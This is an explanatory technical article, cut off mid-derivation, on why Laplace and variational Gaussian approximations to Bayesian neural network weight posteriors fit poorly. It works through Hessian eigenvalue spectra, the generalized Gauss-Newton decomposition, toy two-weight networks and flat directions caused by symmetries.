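# Why Gaussian approximations to the weight posteriors of Bayesian neural networks fail

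## The weight posterior and the Gaussians fitted to it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as the pixels of an image, passes through a series of layers. Each layer forms linear combinations of the previous layer's numbers and applies a fixed nonlinear function, and the last layer gives the output, for example a probability for each possible label. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each in a direction that lowers a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers on the training data. The result is one set of weights, which gives one prediction per input. These predictions are often overconfident, and *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a main reason for interest in the Bayesian alternative.

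A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of weights. This distribution, the weight posterior, is high for weights that fit the training data and were plausible before the data were seen. Networks with different probable weights can make different predictions, and the amount they disagree measures the uncertainty that the data leave. The exact posterior of a realistic network can't be computed, so practitioners usually approximate it with a Gaussian, a many-dimensional bell curve determined by a mean vector and a covariance matrix. This approximation is often poor. Networks with weights drawn from the Gaussian can fit even the training data far worse than the single trained network does, and the uncertainty estimated from them can be too large or too small.

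### From the training loss to the posterior

The vector θ contains all K weights, and the training data D consists of N pairs of an input and a correct output. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that the network with weights θ assigns to all the correct outputs together. In classification, its negative logarithm is the usual cross-entropy loss. In regression, the network's output is the mean of a Gaussian over possible answers, and the negative logarithm is a squared error (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, 2015).

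The prior p(θ) is the distribution over weights before any data. The standard choice makes the weights independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance 1/α. The number α is the prior precision, and a small α means a weak prior that permits large weights. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D), with p(D) = ∫ p(D | θ) p(θ) dθ

It helps to work with the negative logarithm of the numerator, L(θ) = −log p(D | θ) − log p(θ), so that the posterior is proportional to exp(−L(θ)). For regression with noise variance σ² and total squared error E(θ), the formula in Titterington (2004), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks and Related Models*, amounts to

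L(θ) = E(θ)/(2σ²) + (α/2) Σ θᵢ² + constant

The penalty on squared weights is called weight decay. Ordinary training with weight decay therefore searches for the weights with the highest posterior density, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate θ*. Titterington warns that a network's posterior generally has several local maxima, so in practice θ* is whichever one training reached.

For a new input x, the Bayesian prediction is the average of all networks' predictions, each weighted by its posterior probability:

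p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

The predictive distribution averages the networks' predictions, weighted by their posterior probability. Suppose that networks holding 60% of the posterior probability give a label probability 0.99, and the remaining 40% give it 0.2. The average is 0.67, while the MAP network alone might give 0.99. MacKay (1992), in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, argued that a classifier should output this average, and found that a simple approximation to it, made by moderating the MAP network's outputs, improved performance.

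Neither this integral nor p(D) has a closed form, because the network is nonlinear in its weights. Computing them on a grid is also infeasible, because ten values per weight would require 10 to the power K evaluations, and the speech recogniser in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (Graves, 2011) had 139,536 weights. One can instead draw a few dozen sets of weights from the posterior and average their predictions, but drawing from the exact posterior is hard. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo does it only in the limit of long runs. A Gaussian approximation is appealing mostly because it is easy to draw from.

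### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation takes the Gaussian from the shape of L at the MAP estimate. The derivation starts with a second-order Taylor expansion of L around θ*:

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

Here g is the gradient of L at θ* and H is the Hessian, the K-by-K matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum the gradient is zero and the linear term vanishes. Putting what remains into exp(−L) gives

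p(θ | D) ≈ constant × exp(−½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*))

A Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ has a density proportional to exp(−½ (θ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (θ − μ)). Matching the two expressions term by term gives μ = θ* and Σ = H⁻¹, the inverse Hessian. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) mistakenly puts a minus sign in front of this inverse; with L as the loss, the sign is plus. The same step yields an estimate of p(D), which practitioners use to choose α.

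The derivation requires the gradient to be zero, but Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) remark in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* that exact MAP estimates are hard to obtain in deep learning. H must also have positive curvature in every direction, or the expression has no peak. Finally, the neglected higher-order terms must be small wherever the resulting Gaussian has appreciable probability, which can be very far from θ*, and the calculation includes no check that they are.

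H can also be very large. For Graves's speech recogniser, it would have about 19 billion entries. Practitioners therefore keep only its diagonal, blocks of it, or a low-rank part. They also commonly replace the Hessian with the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative curvature.

The approximation dates from the eighteenth century. Denker and LeCun brought it to neural networks in 1990 in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*. They modelled the probability of the weights near a minimum as a Gaussian, kept only the diagonal second derivatives, and multiplied each weight's variance by the squared sensitivity of the output to that weight. Summing these products over the weights gave an error bar on the output. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, developed a full Bayesian treatment that included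 error bars on weights and outputs and a way to compare models. Later authors usually trace the method to that paper.

### Eigenvalues, condition number and concavity in a two-weight network

A network with two weights is enough to show the quantities on which the later argument turns. Let it compute f(x) = w₁w₂x, and let the training data be one pair, x = 1 and y = 1, with noise variance 0.1 and prior precision 0.01. Then, up to a constant,

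L = 5 (w₁w₂ − 1)² + 0.005 (w₁² + w₂²)

Two equally deep minima lie at w₁ = w₂ = 0.9995 and w₁ = w₂ = −0.9995. At the positive minimum, the Hessian's diagonal entries are both 10 and its off-diagonal entries are both 9.98.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. Multiplying this Hessian by (1, 1) gives (19.98, 19.98), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.02, −0.02), so its eigenvalues are 19.98 and 0.02. These are the curvatures of L along the two directions. L changes steeply when both weights grow together, because their product changes, and is almost flat when one grows as the other shrinks.

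Moving a distance t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the quadratic by ½λt², so the density falls as exp(−½λt²), a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1/λ. The variance is 0.05 along (1, 1) and 50 along (1, −1). H is the precision matrix of the Laplace Gaussian, the inverse of its covariance.

The condition number of a matrix is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, here 999, and it is the same for the matrix and its inverse. A matrix is ill-conditioned when this ratio spans many orders of magnitude. Inverting such a matrix magnifies small errors in its smallest eigenvalues. An error of 0.01 in estimating the eigenvalue 0.02 can double the variance from 50 to 100, while the same error in 19.98 barely changes the variance.

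A function is concave where it doesn't curve upward in any direction. The log-posterior is −L plus a constant, so it is concave where the Hessian of L has no negative eigenvalue. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is concave and has the same curvature everywhere, but the log-posterior of the two-weight network is not concave everywhere. At w₁ = w₂ = 0 the Hessian of L has eigenvalues 10.01 and −9.99, and the negative one belongs to the direction that leads up to the two peaks. Concavity also fails right beside the peaks. If both weights grow from 0.9995, their value at one peak, to just past 1.0005, the curvature of L along (1, −1) turns negative. So if training stops slightly off the minimum, the Hessian there can have a negative eigenvalue λ, for which the formula 1/λ gives a negative variance.

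Under the Laplace Gaussian, the point (6, −4) is one standard deviation from the minimum along the flat direction. The network's output there is −24, against a training target of 1. The quadratic approximation gives a rise in L of 0.5 at this point, but the true rise is about 3,125. The mean output over the whole Gaussian is also −24, while the exact posterior gives a mean of about 0.98 and a standard deviation of about 0.32. The weights that fit the data lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, which runs through (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1), but the Gaussian extends along a straight line that touches this curve at one point. The size of the error depends strongly on the prior precision α. With α = 1 instead of 0.01, the variance along the flat direction is only 0.5, and a step of one standard deviation gives an output of 0.65.

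### The variational Gaussian

Variational inference chooses the Gaussian by optimisation. The user fixes a family of distributions q(θ) and searches it for the member closest to the posterior, where closeness means a small reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ posterior) = ∫ q(θ) log [q(θ) / p(θ | D)] dθ

This is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It contains the unknown posterior, but Bayes' theorem turns it into

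KL(q ‖ posterior) = log p(D) − { average over q of log p(D | θ) − KL(q ‖ prior) }

The intractable log p(D) does not depend on q, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the expression in braces. Every part of that expression can be calculated or estimated by sampling. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the expression cannot exceed log p(D), the log evidence, and is therefore called the evidence lower bound.

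The divergence is called "reverse" because it averages over q rather than over the posterior. The penalty is heavy where q has probability and the posterior has almost none, because the logarithm is large there. Regions where the posterior has probability but q has almost none add almost nothing to the integral. As a result, the fitted q tends to be too narrow.

The mean-field restriction makes the weights independent under q, each with its own mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². This takes 2K numbers, where a full covariance needs about K²/2. With derivatives that Graves worked out, the condition for the best variance of each weight is

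1/σᵢ² = α + average over q of the second derivative of −log p(D | θ) with respect to θᵢ

The diagonal Laplace approximation has the same form but uses the second derivative at θ* alone. The variational version averages the second derivative over the region the Gaussian covers, so a steep wall some distance from the centre also affects the fit.

In the two-weight network, the mean-field problem has an exact solution. Around the positive peak, both means are 0.948 and both variances are 0.1. The outputs of sampled networks average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.44, which is much closer to the exact answer than −24 is. But the weights vary far less under this Gaussian than under the exact posterior, where the mean square of each weight is about 21 instead of 1.0. Real networks differ from this one in many ways, but the same two opposite errors recur in them. Some Gaussians extend beyond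 the region of weights that fit the data, and others cover only a small part of it.

Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, introduced the variational route in 1993 for a different purpose, which was to limit overfitting by limiting the information in the weights. A sender transmits noisy weights to a receiver, and the expected description length of a weight is exactly the KL divergence between its Gaussian and the prior. They could compute the expected error exactly only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. Graves attributed the method's eighteen years of disuse to the integrals needed for such expectations, and replaced them with averages over sampled weights. On a standard speech benchmark, fitted means and variances gave a phoneme error rate of 23.8%, against 27.1% for plain maximum-likelihood training.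 This result is weak evidence about the quality of the posterior, because Graves recommended predicting with the single most probable set of weights, which removes the weight noise at test time.

Blundell and colleagues made the sampled gradients unbiased. Each step of their algorithm, Bayes by Backprop, draws standard Gaussian noise ε, sets θ = μ + σε, runs ordinary backpropagation at those weights, and updates μ and σ from the result. The method doubles the number of parameters. On a benchmark of handwritten digits, it performed about as well as dropout, a common method that regularises networks by randomly deleting units.

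### Measures of predictive quality

Negative log-likelihood is the average of −log p(y | x, D) over test examples with correct label y. A probability of 0.5 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the average. Negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, meaning the true probabilities achieve the best expected score.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the predictions it makes with confidence 0.7 are right. The common summary is expected calibration error (ECE). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) defines it by sorting predictions into equally wide bins of confidence, taking the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Because the gaps are absolute, ECE treats overconfidence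 and underconfidence alike. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, computes an ECE of 0.104 for nine predictions in five bins. With ten bins, the same predictions give 0.18 or 0.24, depending on which bin a confidence of exactly 0.70 falls into. Pavlovic also points out that a model can get an ECE of zero by always predicting the most common class with that class's frequency as its confidence. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) lists dependence on bins as the general weakness of measures like ECE and includes proper scoring rules among the alternatives.

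A third use of uncertainty is to flag inputs unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a digit recogniser. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the rate of correct flags against the rate of false alarms as the threshold varies. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) interprets AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector scores 1, and *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) notes that chance scores 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the inputs are ranked, so multiplying every uncertainty score by ten leaves it unchanged, and a Gaussian with a badly wrong width can still score well.

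### The charge against the Gaussian

Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023) raise two objections to these Gaussians in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*. They say that the log-posterior is not even locally concave, citing curvature measurements by Sagun and colleagues (2016), and that the covariance is typically ill-conditioned, citing *Laplace Redux* and Farquhar and colleagues (2020). They add that averaging over networks sampled from the Laplace Gaussian usually gives poor predictions, even for small models. They still consider a Gaussian serviceable, and attribute the problem to applying it in the raw weight space, where it cannot follow the shape of the loss.

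*Laplace Redux* mostly argues that the Laplace approximation performs competitively and takes little compute. Daxberger and colleagues concede that sampled predictions can be poor, but they cite another explanation from Immer and colleagues, which is that the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix belongs to a linearised version of the network, while the sampled weights are used in the original network.

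Ill-conditioning alone cannot explain the failure. If a regression model is linear in its weights, with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the loss L is exactly quadratic and the Laplace approximation is exact, whatever the condition number. A variance of 50 along a flat direction is harmful only if the loss does not stay flat that far out.

A Gaussian approximation can also fail when the log-posterior is concave. Bergamin and colleagues illustrate the failure with logistic regression, a linear classifier, on two classes that a straight line separates. Its log-posterior is concave under a Gaussian prior, but the Laplace Gaussian still puts substantial probability where the true posterior is close to zero, and weights drawn from there classify poorly.

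## Measurements of curvature in trained networks

The shape of the Laplace approximation depends entirely on the Hessian at one point, so researchers have checked it by computing that Hessian's eigenvalues in real networks. They have found a few large eigenvalues, very many close to zero, and some that are slightly negative. The claim that the log-posterior is not even locally concave rests on the negative ones, but whether they support it depends on which part of the Hessian they come from.

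### The part of the Hessian that can be negative

Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, split the Hessian by applying the chain rule twice. Take a network with a single output f, and let ℓₙ be the loss on training example n as a function of that output. With the Gaussian prior included, the Hessian of L is

H = Σₙ ℓₙ″ ∇fₙ ∇fₙᵀ + Σₙ ℓₙ′ ∇²fₙ + αI

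Here ∇f is the vector of the output's derivatives with respect to the weights, ∇²f is the matrix of its second derivatives, and I is the identity matrix. The first sum is the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN). The second is called the residual term because ℓ′ measures how far the output is from its target. For squared error, ℓ′ is (f − y)/σ². For cross-entropy with two classes, it is p − 1, up to sign, where p is the probability the network gives the correct label.

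The curvature of the GGN along any direction v is Σₙ ℓₙ″ (∇fₙ · v)². The factor ℓ″ is 1/σ² for squared error and p(1 − p) for cross-entropy. Neither is ever negative, so the GGN has no negative eigenvalues. The prior adds α to every eigenvalue, so any negative curvature in the Hessian must come from the residual term. If the network were linear in its weights, ∇²f and hence the residual term would be zero, and the GGN plus the prior would be the exact Hessian.

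At the positive peak of the two-weight network from the previous section, the residual w₁w₂ − 1 is only −0.001. The GGN has eigenvalue 19.98 along (1, 1) and exactly 0 along (1, −1). The residual term contributes −0.01 and 0.01 along these directions, and the prior adds 0.01 to each, which gives the totals of 19.98 and 0.02 found earlier. At the origin, ∇f is zero, so the GGN vanishes. The eigenvalue of −9.99 there is the sum of −10 from the residual term and 0.01 from the prior.

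Sagun, Evci and colleagues argue that one can ignore the residual term late in training if the residuals are uncorrelated with the second derivatives. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) also treats the GGN as increasingly accurate as the loss falls. This assumption is safer for squared error than for cross-entropy. As the predicted probability p of the correct class approaches 1, the cross-entropy residual 1 − p shrinks, but the factor p(1 − p) in the GGN shrinks at the same rate, so high confidence alone doesn't make the residual term negligible beside the GGN.

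### Negative eigenvalues and the unfinished search for the mode

At an exact mode of the posterior, H can't have a negative eigenvalue. If it had one, a short step along the eigenvector would lower L, and the point would not be a minimum. A negative eigenvalue at the end of training therefore means that training did not stop at a mode.

*Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, 2016), which Bergamin and colleagues cite for non-concavity, describes this situation. Small negative eigenvalues remained after training, but the gradient norm was still about 10⁻⁴ in the main example, and the paper notes that training had technically not reached a critical point. The 2017 paper again reports negative eigenvalues after the loss had stopped falling, all much smaller in magnitude than the largest positive ones, and the researchers presumed that the training algorithm had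 caused them.

The two-weight network showed that the curvature can be negative at a point just off a minimum. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) uses a simpler function, (x² + y² − 1)², whose minima form a circle of radius 1. At (0.99, 0), just inside the circle, the curvature in the y direction is −0.08, although there is no negative curvature on the circle itself.

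If this reading is right, negative eigenvalues should shrink toward zero as the fit improves. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) predicted that their sum would be proportional to the training loss, and found a linear relationship in an experiment. The decomposition suggests the same relationship for cross-entropy, because the residual 1 − p and the loss −log p are nearly equal when p is close to 1.

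Many published spectra cover only the data loss and leave out weight decay, which makes them harder to interpret. At an exact MAP estimate, the eigenvalues of H are at least zero, so those of the Hessian of the summed data loss are at least −α. A slightly negative eigenvalue of the data-loss Hessian can therefore occur at an exact MAP estimate.

Away from the mode, though, the log-posterior is non-concave however well one optimises. Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's outputs, and the Gaussian prior gives every ordering the same density, so a MAP estimate has many copies with equal posterior density. If the log-posterior were concave, the average of all these copies would have at least that density. But in that average, every hidden unit in the layer has the same weights, so the layer computes only one feature. Concavity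 would require a network with this restriction to do as well as the trained one. Bergamin and colleagues are therefore right that no single Gaussian matches the posterior's shape, but the negative eigenvalues measured at the end of training are poor evidence for this.

### Spectra from 18 weights to 120 billion

Sagun and colleagues computed their first spectra exactly, which restricted them to tiny networks. In one experiment, they trained networks with between 18 and 434 weights to separate two clusters of points in the plane. After training, two eigenvalues were clearly larger than the rest, nearly all of which were close to zero. Adding weights only added eigenvalues near zero. Making the clusters overlap more increased the two large eigenvalues.

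In the 2017 paper, Sagun and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 30 units and varied the number of clusters from 2 to 50. The number of large eigenvalues matched the number of classes exactly. They attributed part of the flatness to a shortage of data. Each example adds a rank-one matrix to the GGN, so with M weights and N examples, at least M − N of the GGN's eigenvalues must be zero.

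Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, doubted that one could extrapolate from networks with thousands of weights to modern image classifiers with tens of millions. A Hessian H of that size is too large to store, but multiplying it by a vector v takes little computation, because the product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. The Lanczos algorithm uses a series of such products to build a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the extreme eigenvalues of H. Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, used such products to estimate a smoothed density of eigenvalues for networks with more than ten million weights, replacing each eigenvalue with a narrow Gaussian. This density shows the outliers well, but it can't separate an eigenvalue of zero from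 one much smaller than the smoothing width. This is a problem for the Laplace approximation, because the smallest eigenvalues determine its largest variances.

Researchers have since found the same pattern in many architectures, according to a review in Arjevani (2026), *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: The Origin of Symmetry and Its Breaking*. Arjevani also shows that a shortage of data can't be the main cause of the flatness, because the many near-zero eigenvalues persist when examples far outnumber weights. They persist even when the loss is averaged over the whole data distribution, where the bound M − N no longer guarantees any zero eigenvalues. Arjevani traces the pattern to a nearby, more symmetric version of the problem, whose Hessian has many eigenvalues of exactly zero.

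Hessian spectra can now be estimated for large language models too. *HessFormer* (2025) argued for computing them at 70 billion weights, and Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated one for OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion. They found very large negative eigenvalues. This is weak evidence about the shape of a posterior at its mode, because they evaluated the loss on short passages of Wikipedia text, while OpenAI has not disclosed the training data, and a model need not be at a minimum of a loss it wasn't trained on. Granziol and Juarev themselves call their plot of the spectrum only indicative. They were also limited to ten Lanczos steps, which yield at most ten estimated eigenvalues per starting vector.

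Their experiments on a smaller model, Pythia-160M, used text from its actual training set. The spectrum again had isolated large eigenvalues, and it barely changed when they used 30 times as much text.

### Near-zero eigenvalues in a network with 410,880 weights

Kühn and Rosenow studied the flat directions themselves. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units, ten outputs and no biases, which gave it 410,880 weights. The hidden units were ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Test accuracy was about 53%, which is normal for such a simple design.

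Their explanation starts with a network without the nonlinearity, in which two layers compute W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix M, changing the layers to W₂M⁻¹ and MW₁ leaves the output unchanged, so every such change gives a direction in which the loss is flat. ReLUs break most of these symmetries, but Kühn and Rosenow propose that they break them only weakly, leaving a small curvature. When they gradually increased the nonlinearity in a two-layer model from ε = 0 (linear) to ε = 1 (ReLU), the near-zero eigenvalues grew almost exactly as ε². The directions that stayed completely flat were those that multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

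To test the idea on the CIFAR-10 network, they copied the trained weights into a comparison network without ReLUs. They had preprocessed the images so that the 100 directions in pixel space with 90% of the variance all had equal variance, and for the comparison they set the variance in the other directions to zero. There are nine effective outputs, because adding the same number to all ten leaves the class probabilities unchanged. The comparison network therefore has curvature in 100 × 9 = 900 directions in weight space and none in the other 409,980. Of these flat directions, 383,232 don't change the output for any input, and 26,748 change only the network's response to low-variance features of the images.

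If the explanation is right, the steepest eigenvectors of the real network should lie almost entirely outside this flat subspace, whereas a random vector would have 99.8% of its squared length inside it. Kühn and Rosenow computed the 5,000 largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors. All but nine of the leading 900 eigenvectors had hardly any of their length in the flat subspace, and the later ones lay almost entirely within it. The 5,000 eigenvectors covered 95% of the 900-dimensional steep subspace, leaving 5% for the 405,880 that were not computed. With the images' original variances, the transition between the two groups was gradual and the coverage was 88%.

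This is good evidence about which directions are flat, at least in one small fully connected network. It is weaker evidence about how flat they are, because nobody has computed the smallest eigenvalues individually and training did not end at an exact critical point. The amount of data does not by itself force any directions in this network to be flat, because 50,000 training images with nine effective outputs each could in principle constrain 450,000 directions, more than the network has.

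### The distance from the MAP estimate to a Laplace sample

If the 409,980 directions are exactly flat and the prior precision α is 1, the data add nothing to the precision in these directions, and the Laplace Gaussian has the prior's variance of 1 in each. Across these directions, the squared distance of a sample from the MAP estimate is a sum of 409,980 independent terms with mean 1. The distance is therefore close to √409,980, or about 640, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The 900 steep directions would add less than one unit to this distance even if they were flat too.

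A distance of 640 is large for this network. Under the random initialisation that Kühn and Rosenow used, the weight vector starts with a length of about 20. A typical first-layer weight starts with a magnitude of about 0.025, and a Laplace sample adds noise of about 1 to it. The loss generally doesn't stay flat over such a long step, so the network no longer fits the data.

Measurements at the centre don't show how far the flatness extends. In *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss*, Omae, Sakai and colleagues (2026) confine their analysis to the immediate neighbourhood of a critical point, and a Laplace sample falls far outside it. Their remark that higher-order terms dominate the Taylor expansion beyond a distance of 1 can't be a general rule, because an exactly quadratic loss has no higher-order terms.

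The posterior depends on the loss summed over the training examples, but Kühn and Rosenow, like Sagun and colleagues, report eigenvalues of the mean loss, so the calculation has to multiply them by the number of examples. With 50,000 examples, an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁴, which can look like zero on a plot of the mean loss, becomes 5. If every flat direction had that much curvature, its precision would be 6 instead of 1, and the distance would fall from 640 to about 260.

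The same conversion applies to weight decay. Kühn and Rosenow trained with a decay coefficient of 10⁻⁴, which in their convention adds 2 × 10⁻⁴ to each eigenvalue of the mean loss's Hessian. The matching prior precision is 50,000 times this, or 10, and the distance is about 200. Inverting the Hessian of the mean loss by mistake would give about 45,000.

These numbers can also be used to estimate how ill-conditioned the covariance is. If the loss is flat in some direction, the smallest eigenvalue of the precision matrix is α, so the condition number is roughly the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the summed loss divided by α. If the largest Hessian eigenvalue of the mean loss were 10, the condition number with 50,000 examples and α = 1 would be about 500,000. The conditioning therefore depends on the prior, through α, as much as on the network.

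### What the numerical fixes discard

The usual fixes for negative eigenvalues and for the size of H each change the Gaussian, sometimes drastically. The table compares several of them with the exact Hessian, along the flat direction of the two-weight network:

| Matrix used for the precision | What it leaves out | Variance along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian | Nothing | 50 |
| GGN plus prior | The residual term | 100 |
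| Exact Hessian, damped by 1 | The width set by the prior | 0.98 |
| Diagonal of the Hessian | All correlations between weights | 0.1 |
| One block per layer | Correlations between layers | 0.1 |

Clamping replaces each negative eigenvalue with a small positive floor. This ignores the increase in density along that direction and lets the floor determine the variance. If training of the two-weight network stopped at w₁ = w₂ = 1.001, the eigenvalue along (1, −1) would be −0.01. A floor of 10⁻³ would give a variance of 1,000 in that direction, and a floor of 10⁻⁶ would give 1,000,000.

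Damping adds a constant δ to every eigenvalue, which makes the matrix positive definite if δ exceeds the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue. This is arithmetically the same as raising the prior precision from α to α + δ after training. In the CIFAR-10 example, damping by 99 would reduce the distance from 640 to 64. Networks sampled from the damped Gaussian may well predict better, but the Gaussian no longer approximates the posterior under the stated prior. The same problem arises when the prior precision is chosen for its effect on predictions.

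In the two-weight network, the diagonal approximation misses the flat direction completely because each weight looks well determined on its own. A cruder covariance can still give better samples because it is narrower. With the diagonal approximation, sampled outputs average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.46, while with the exact Hessian they average −24.

A Kronecker-factored approximation keeps a separate block for each layer and writes it as a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the full block has about 155 billion entries and the two factors together have about 9.5 million. The approximation discards all curvature between layers, so it can't represent how a change in one layer compensates for a change in another, as in the symmetries that Kühn and Rosenow describe.

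The missing curvature can be substantial. Singh and colleagues show that in a two-layer linear network with standardised inputs, the largest GGN eigenvalue is the sum of one contribution from each layer, whereas treating the layers as separate blocks gives only the larger of the two. Granziol and Juarev tested the assumption that layers don't interact on Qwen-0.6B, a language model with 28 layers. They multiplied the Hessian by a random vector, repeated the multiplication after setting the vector's entries to zero for all but one layer, and compared the results within that layer. The average relative error was 0.94, where 0 would mean no interaction. On a 1.3-billion-weight coding model it was 1.21. With random vectors and exact arithmetic the average error should not exceed about 1, so numerical noise probably explains part of the second figure.

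The GGN is the most common remedy for negative eigenvalues, and it removes all of them. Bergamin and colleagues list it among the standard tricks but report that sampled predictions are usually still poor, so negative curvature at the centre can't be the cause of the failure. In the two-weight network, the GGN makes the predictions worse. Dropping the residual term halves the small curvature along (1, −1), and the average output of the sampled networks goes from −24 to −49, against a training target of 1.

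## Mathematics of directions that the data do not fix

In a model that is linear in its weights, a direction that is flat at the MAP estimate is flat everywhere, so a large variance along it does not worsen the fit. In a network, the weights that fit the data usually lie on a curved surface, so a long straight step from the MAP estimate leaves that surface.

### A straight line of good weights and a curved one

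In the linear model f(x) = w₁ + w₂x with prior precision α = 0.1, enough observations at x = 1, y = 1 fix the output there at almost exactly 1. The weights that fit the data then lie very close to the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. The posterior is centred at (0.5, 0.5), and its variance along (1, −1) is the prior's variance, 1/α = 10, so the standard deviation in that direction is 3.16. Moving one standard deviation from the centre along the line gives the weights (2.74, −1.74). The output at x = 1 is still 1, but the output at x = 3 changes from 2 to −2.47. This large spread is correct because observations at a single x can't determine a slope.

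Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, use a network that is hardly bigger, f(x) = w₁ ReLU(w₂x). Multiplying w₂ by a positive number and dividing w₁ by the same number leaves its output unchanged at every x. Give it the same data and the same prior, and let β be the number of observations divided by the noise variance. Then

L = (β/2)(w₁ ReLU(w₂) − 1)² + 0.05 (w₁² + w₂²)

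The weights that fit the data well now lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1 with w₂ positive. At the MAP estimate, both weights equal √(1 − α/β), which is very close to 1 when there is plenty of data. The gradient of the output there is (1, 1), so the GGN has eigenvalue 2β along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). Adding the prior gives a precision of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 3.16 along (1, −1), the same as in the linear model.

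The training target is 1. A step of length t along the tangent gives an output of 1 − t²/2 as long as w₂ stays positive. One standard deviation in one direction leads to (−1.24, 3.24), where the output is −4. The same distance in the other direction leads to (3.24, −1.24), where the ReLU outputs 0 and so does the network. Over the whole Gaussian, the mean output is about −1.9, a third of the sampled networks output exactly zero, and only about a quarter come within 0.5 of the target.

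Using the full Hessian instead of the GGN helps a little. At the MAP estimate, with w² = 1 − α/β, its diagonal entries are βw² + α and its off-diagonal entries are β(2w² − 1). The curvature along (1, −1) is the difference between the two:

βw² + α − β(2w² − 1) = β(1 − w²) + α = 2α

The Hessian gives curvature 2α where the GGN gives α. The extra α comes from the residual term and doesn't vanish with more data, because the residual shrinks as α/β but β observations' worth of it add up to α. Kühn and Rosenow give the general rule that a continuous symmetry produces an exact zero eigenvalue of the data loss's Hessian only where the gradient of the data loss is zero. At a MAP estimate that gradient isn't zero, because it has to balance the gradient of the prior term. With curvature 2α, the standard deviation falls to 2.24 and the mean output rises to about −0.6, which is still a bad fit.

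The Gaussian's main error in this example is the direction of its spread, which follows the tangent instead of the curve. Its width matters less, because the exact posterior is wide too. Setting w₁ = eᵗ and w₂ = e⁻ᵗ makes t measure position along the curve. With plentiful data, the posterior density of t is proportional to exp(−α cosh 2t), and each weight has a standard deviation of 1.37, against 1.58 under the full-Hessian Gaussian. Narrowing the Gaussian to match would raise its mean output only from −0.6 to about −0.25, while the posterior's networks output 1.

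David (2025), in *Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks*, argues that a single ellipsoid can't be both narrow enough to fit a curved valley and long enough to cover it. The Laplace approximation is long but fits the valley poorly, while the mean-field Gaussian of the first section fits more closely but is too short.

### The image and the kernel of the GGN

Roy and colleagues generalise this picture to networks of any size. For N training examples, C outputs and K weights, let J be the NC × K matrix of derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights. The kernel of J is the set of directions v with Jv = 0, along which no training output changes to first order. If the loss has positive curvature in every output, the GGN has the same kernel. With cross-entropy, the GGN's kernel also contains the directions that, within each example, shift all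 outputs equally. The directions at right angles to the kernel form the image of the GGN.

Let the columns of U₁ be the eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, let Λ be the diagonal matrix of those eigenvalues, and let the columns of U₂ span the kernel. The Laplace covariance then splits in two:

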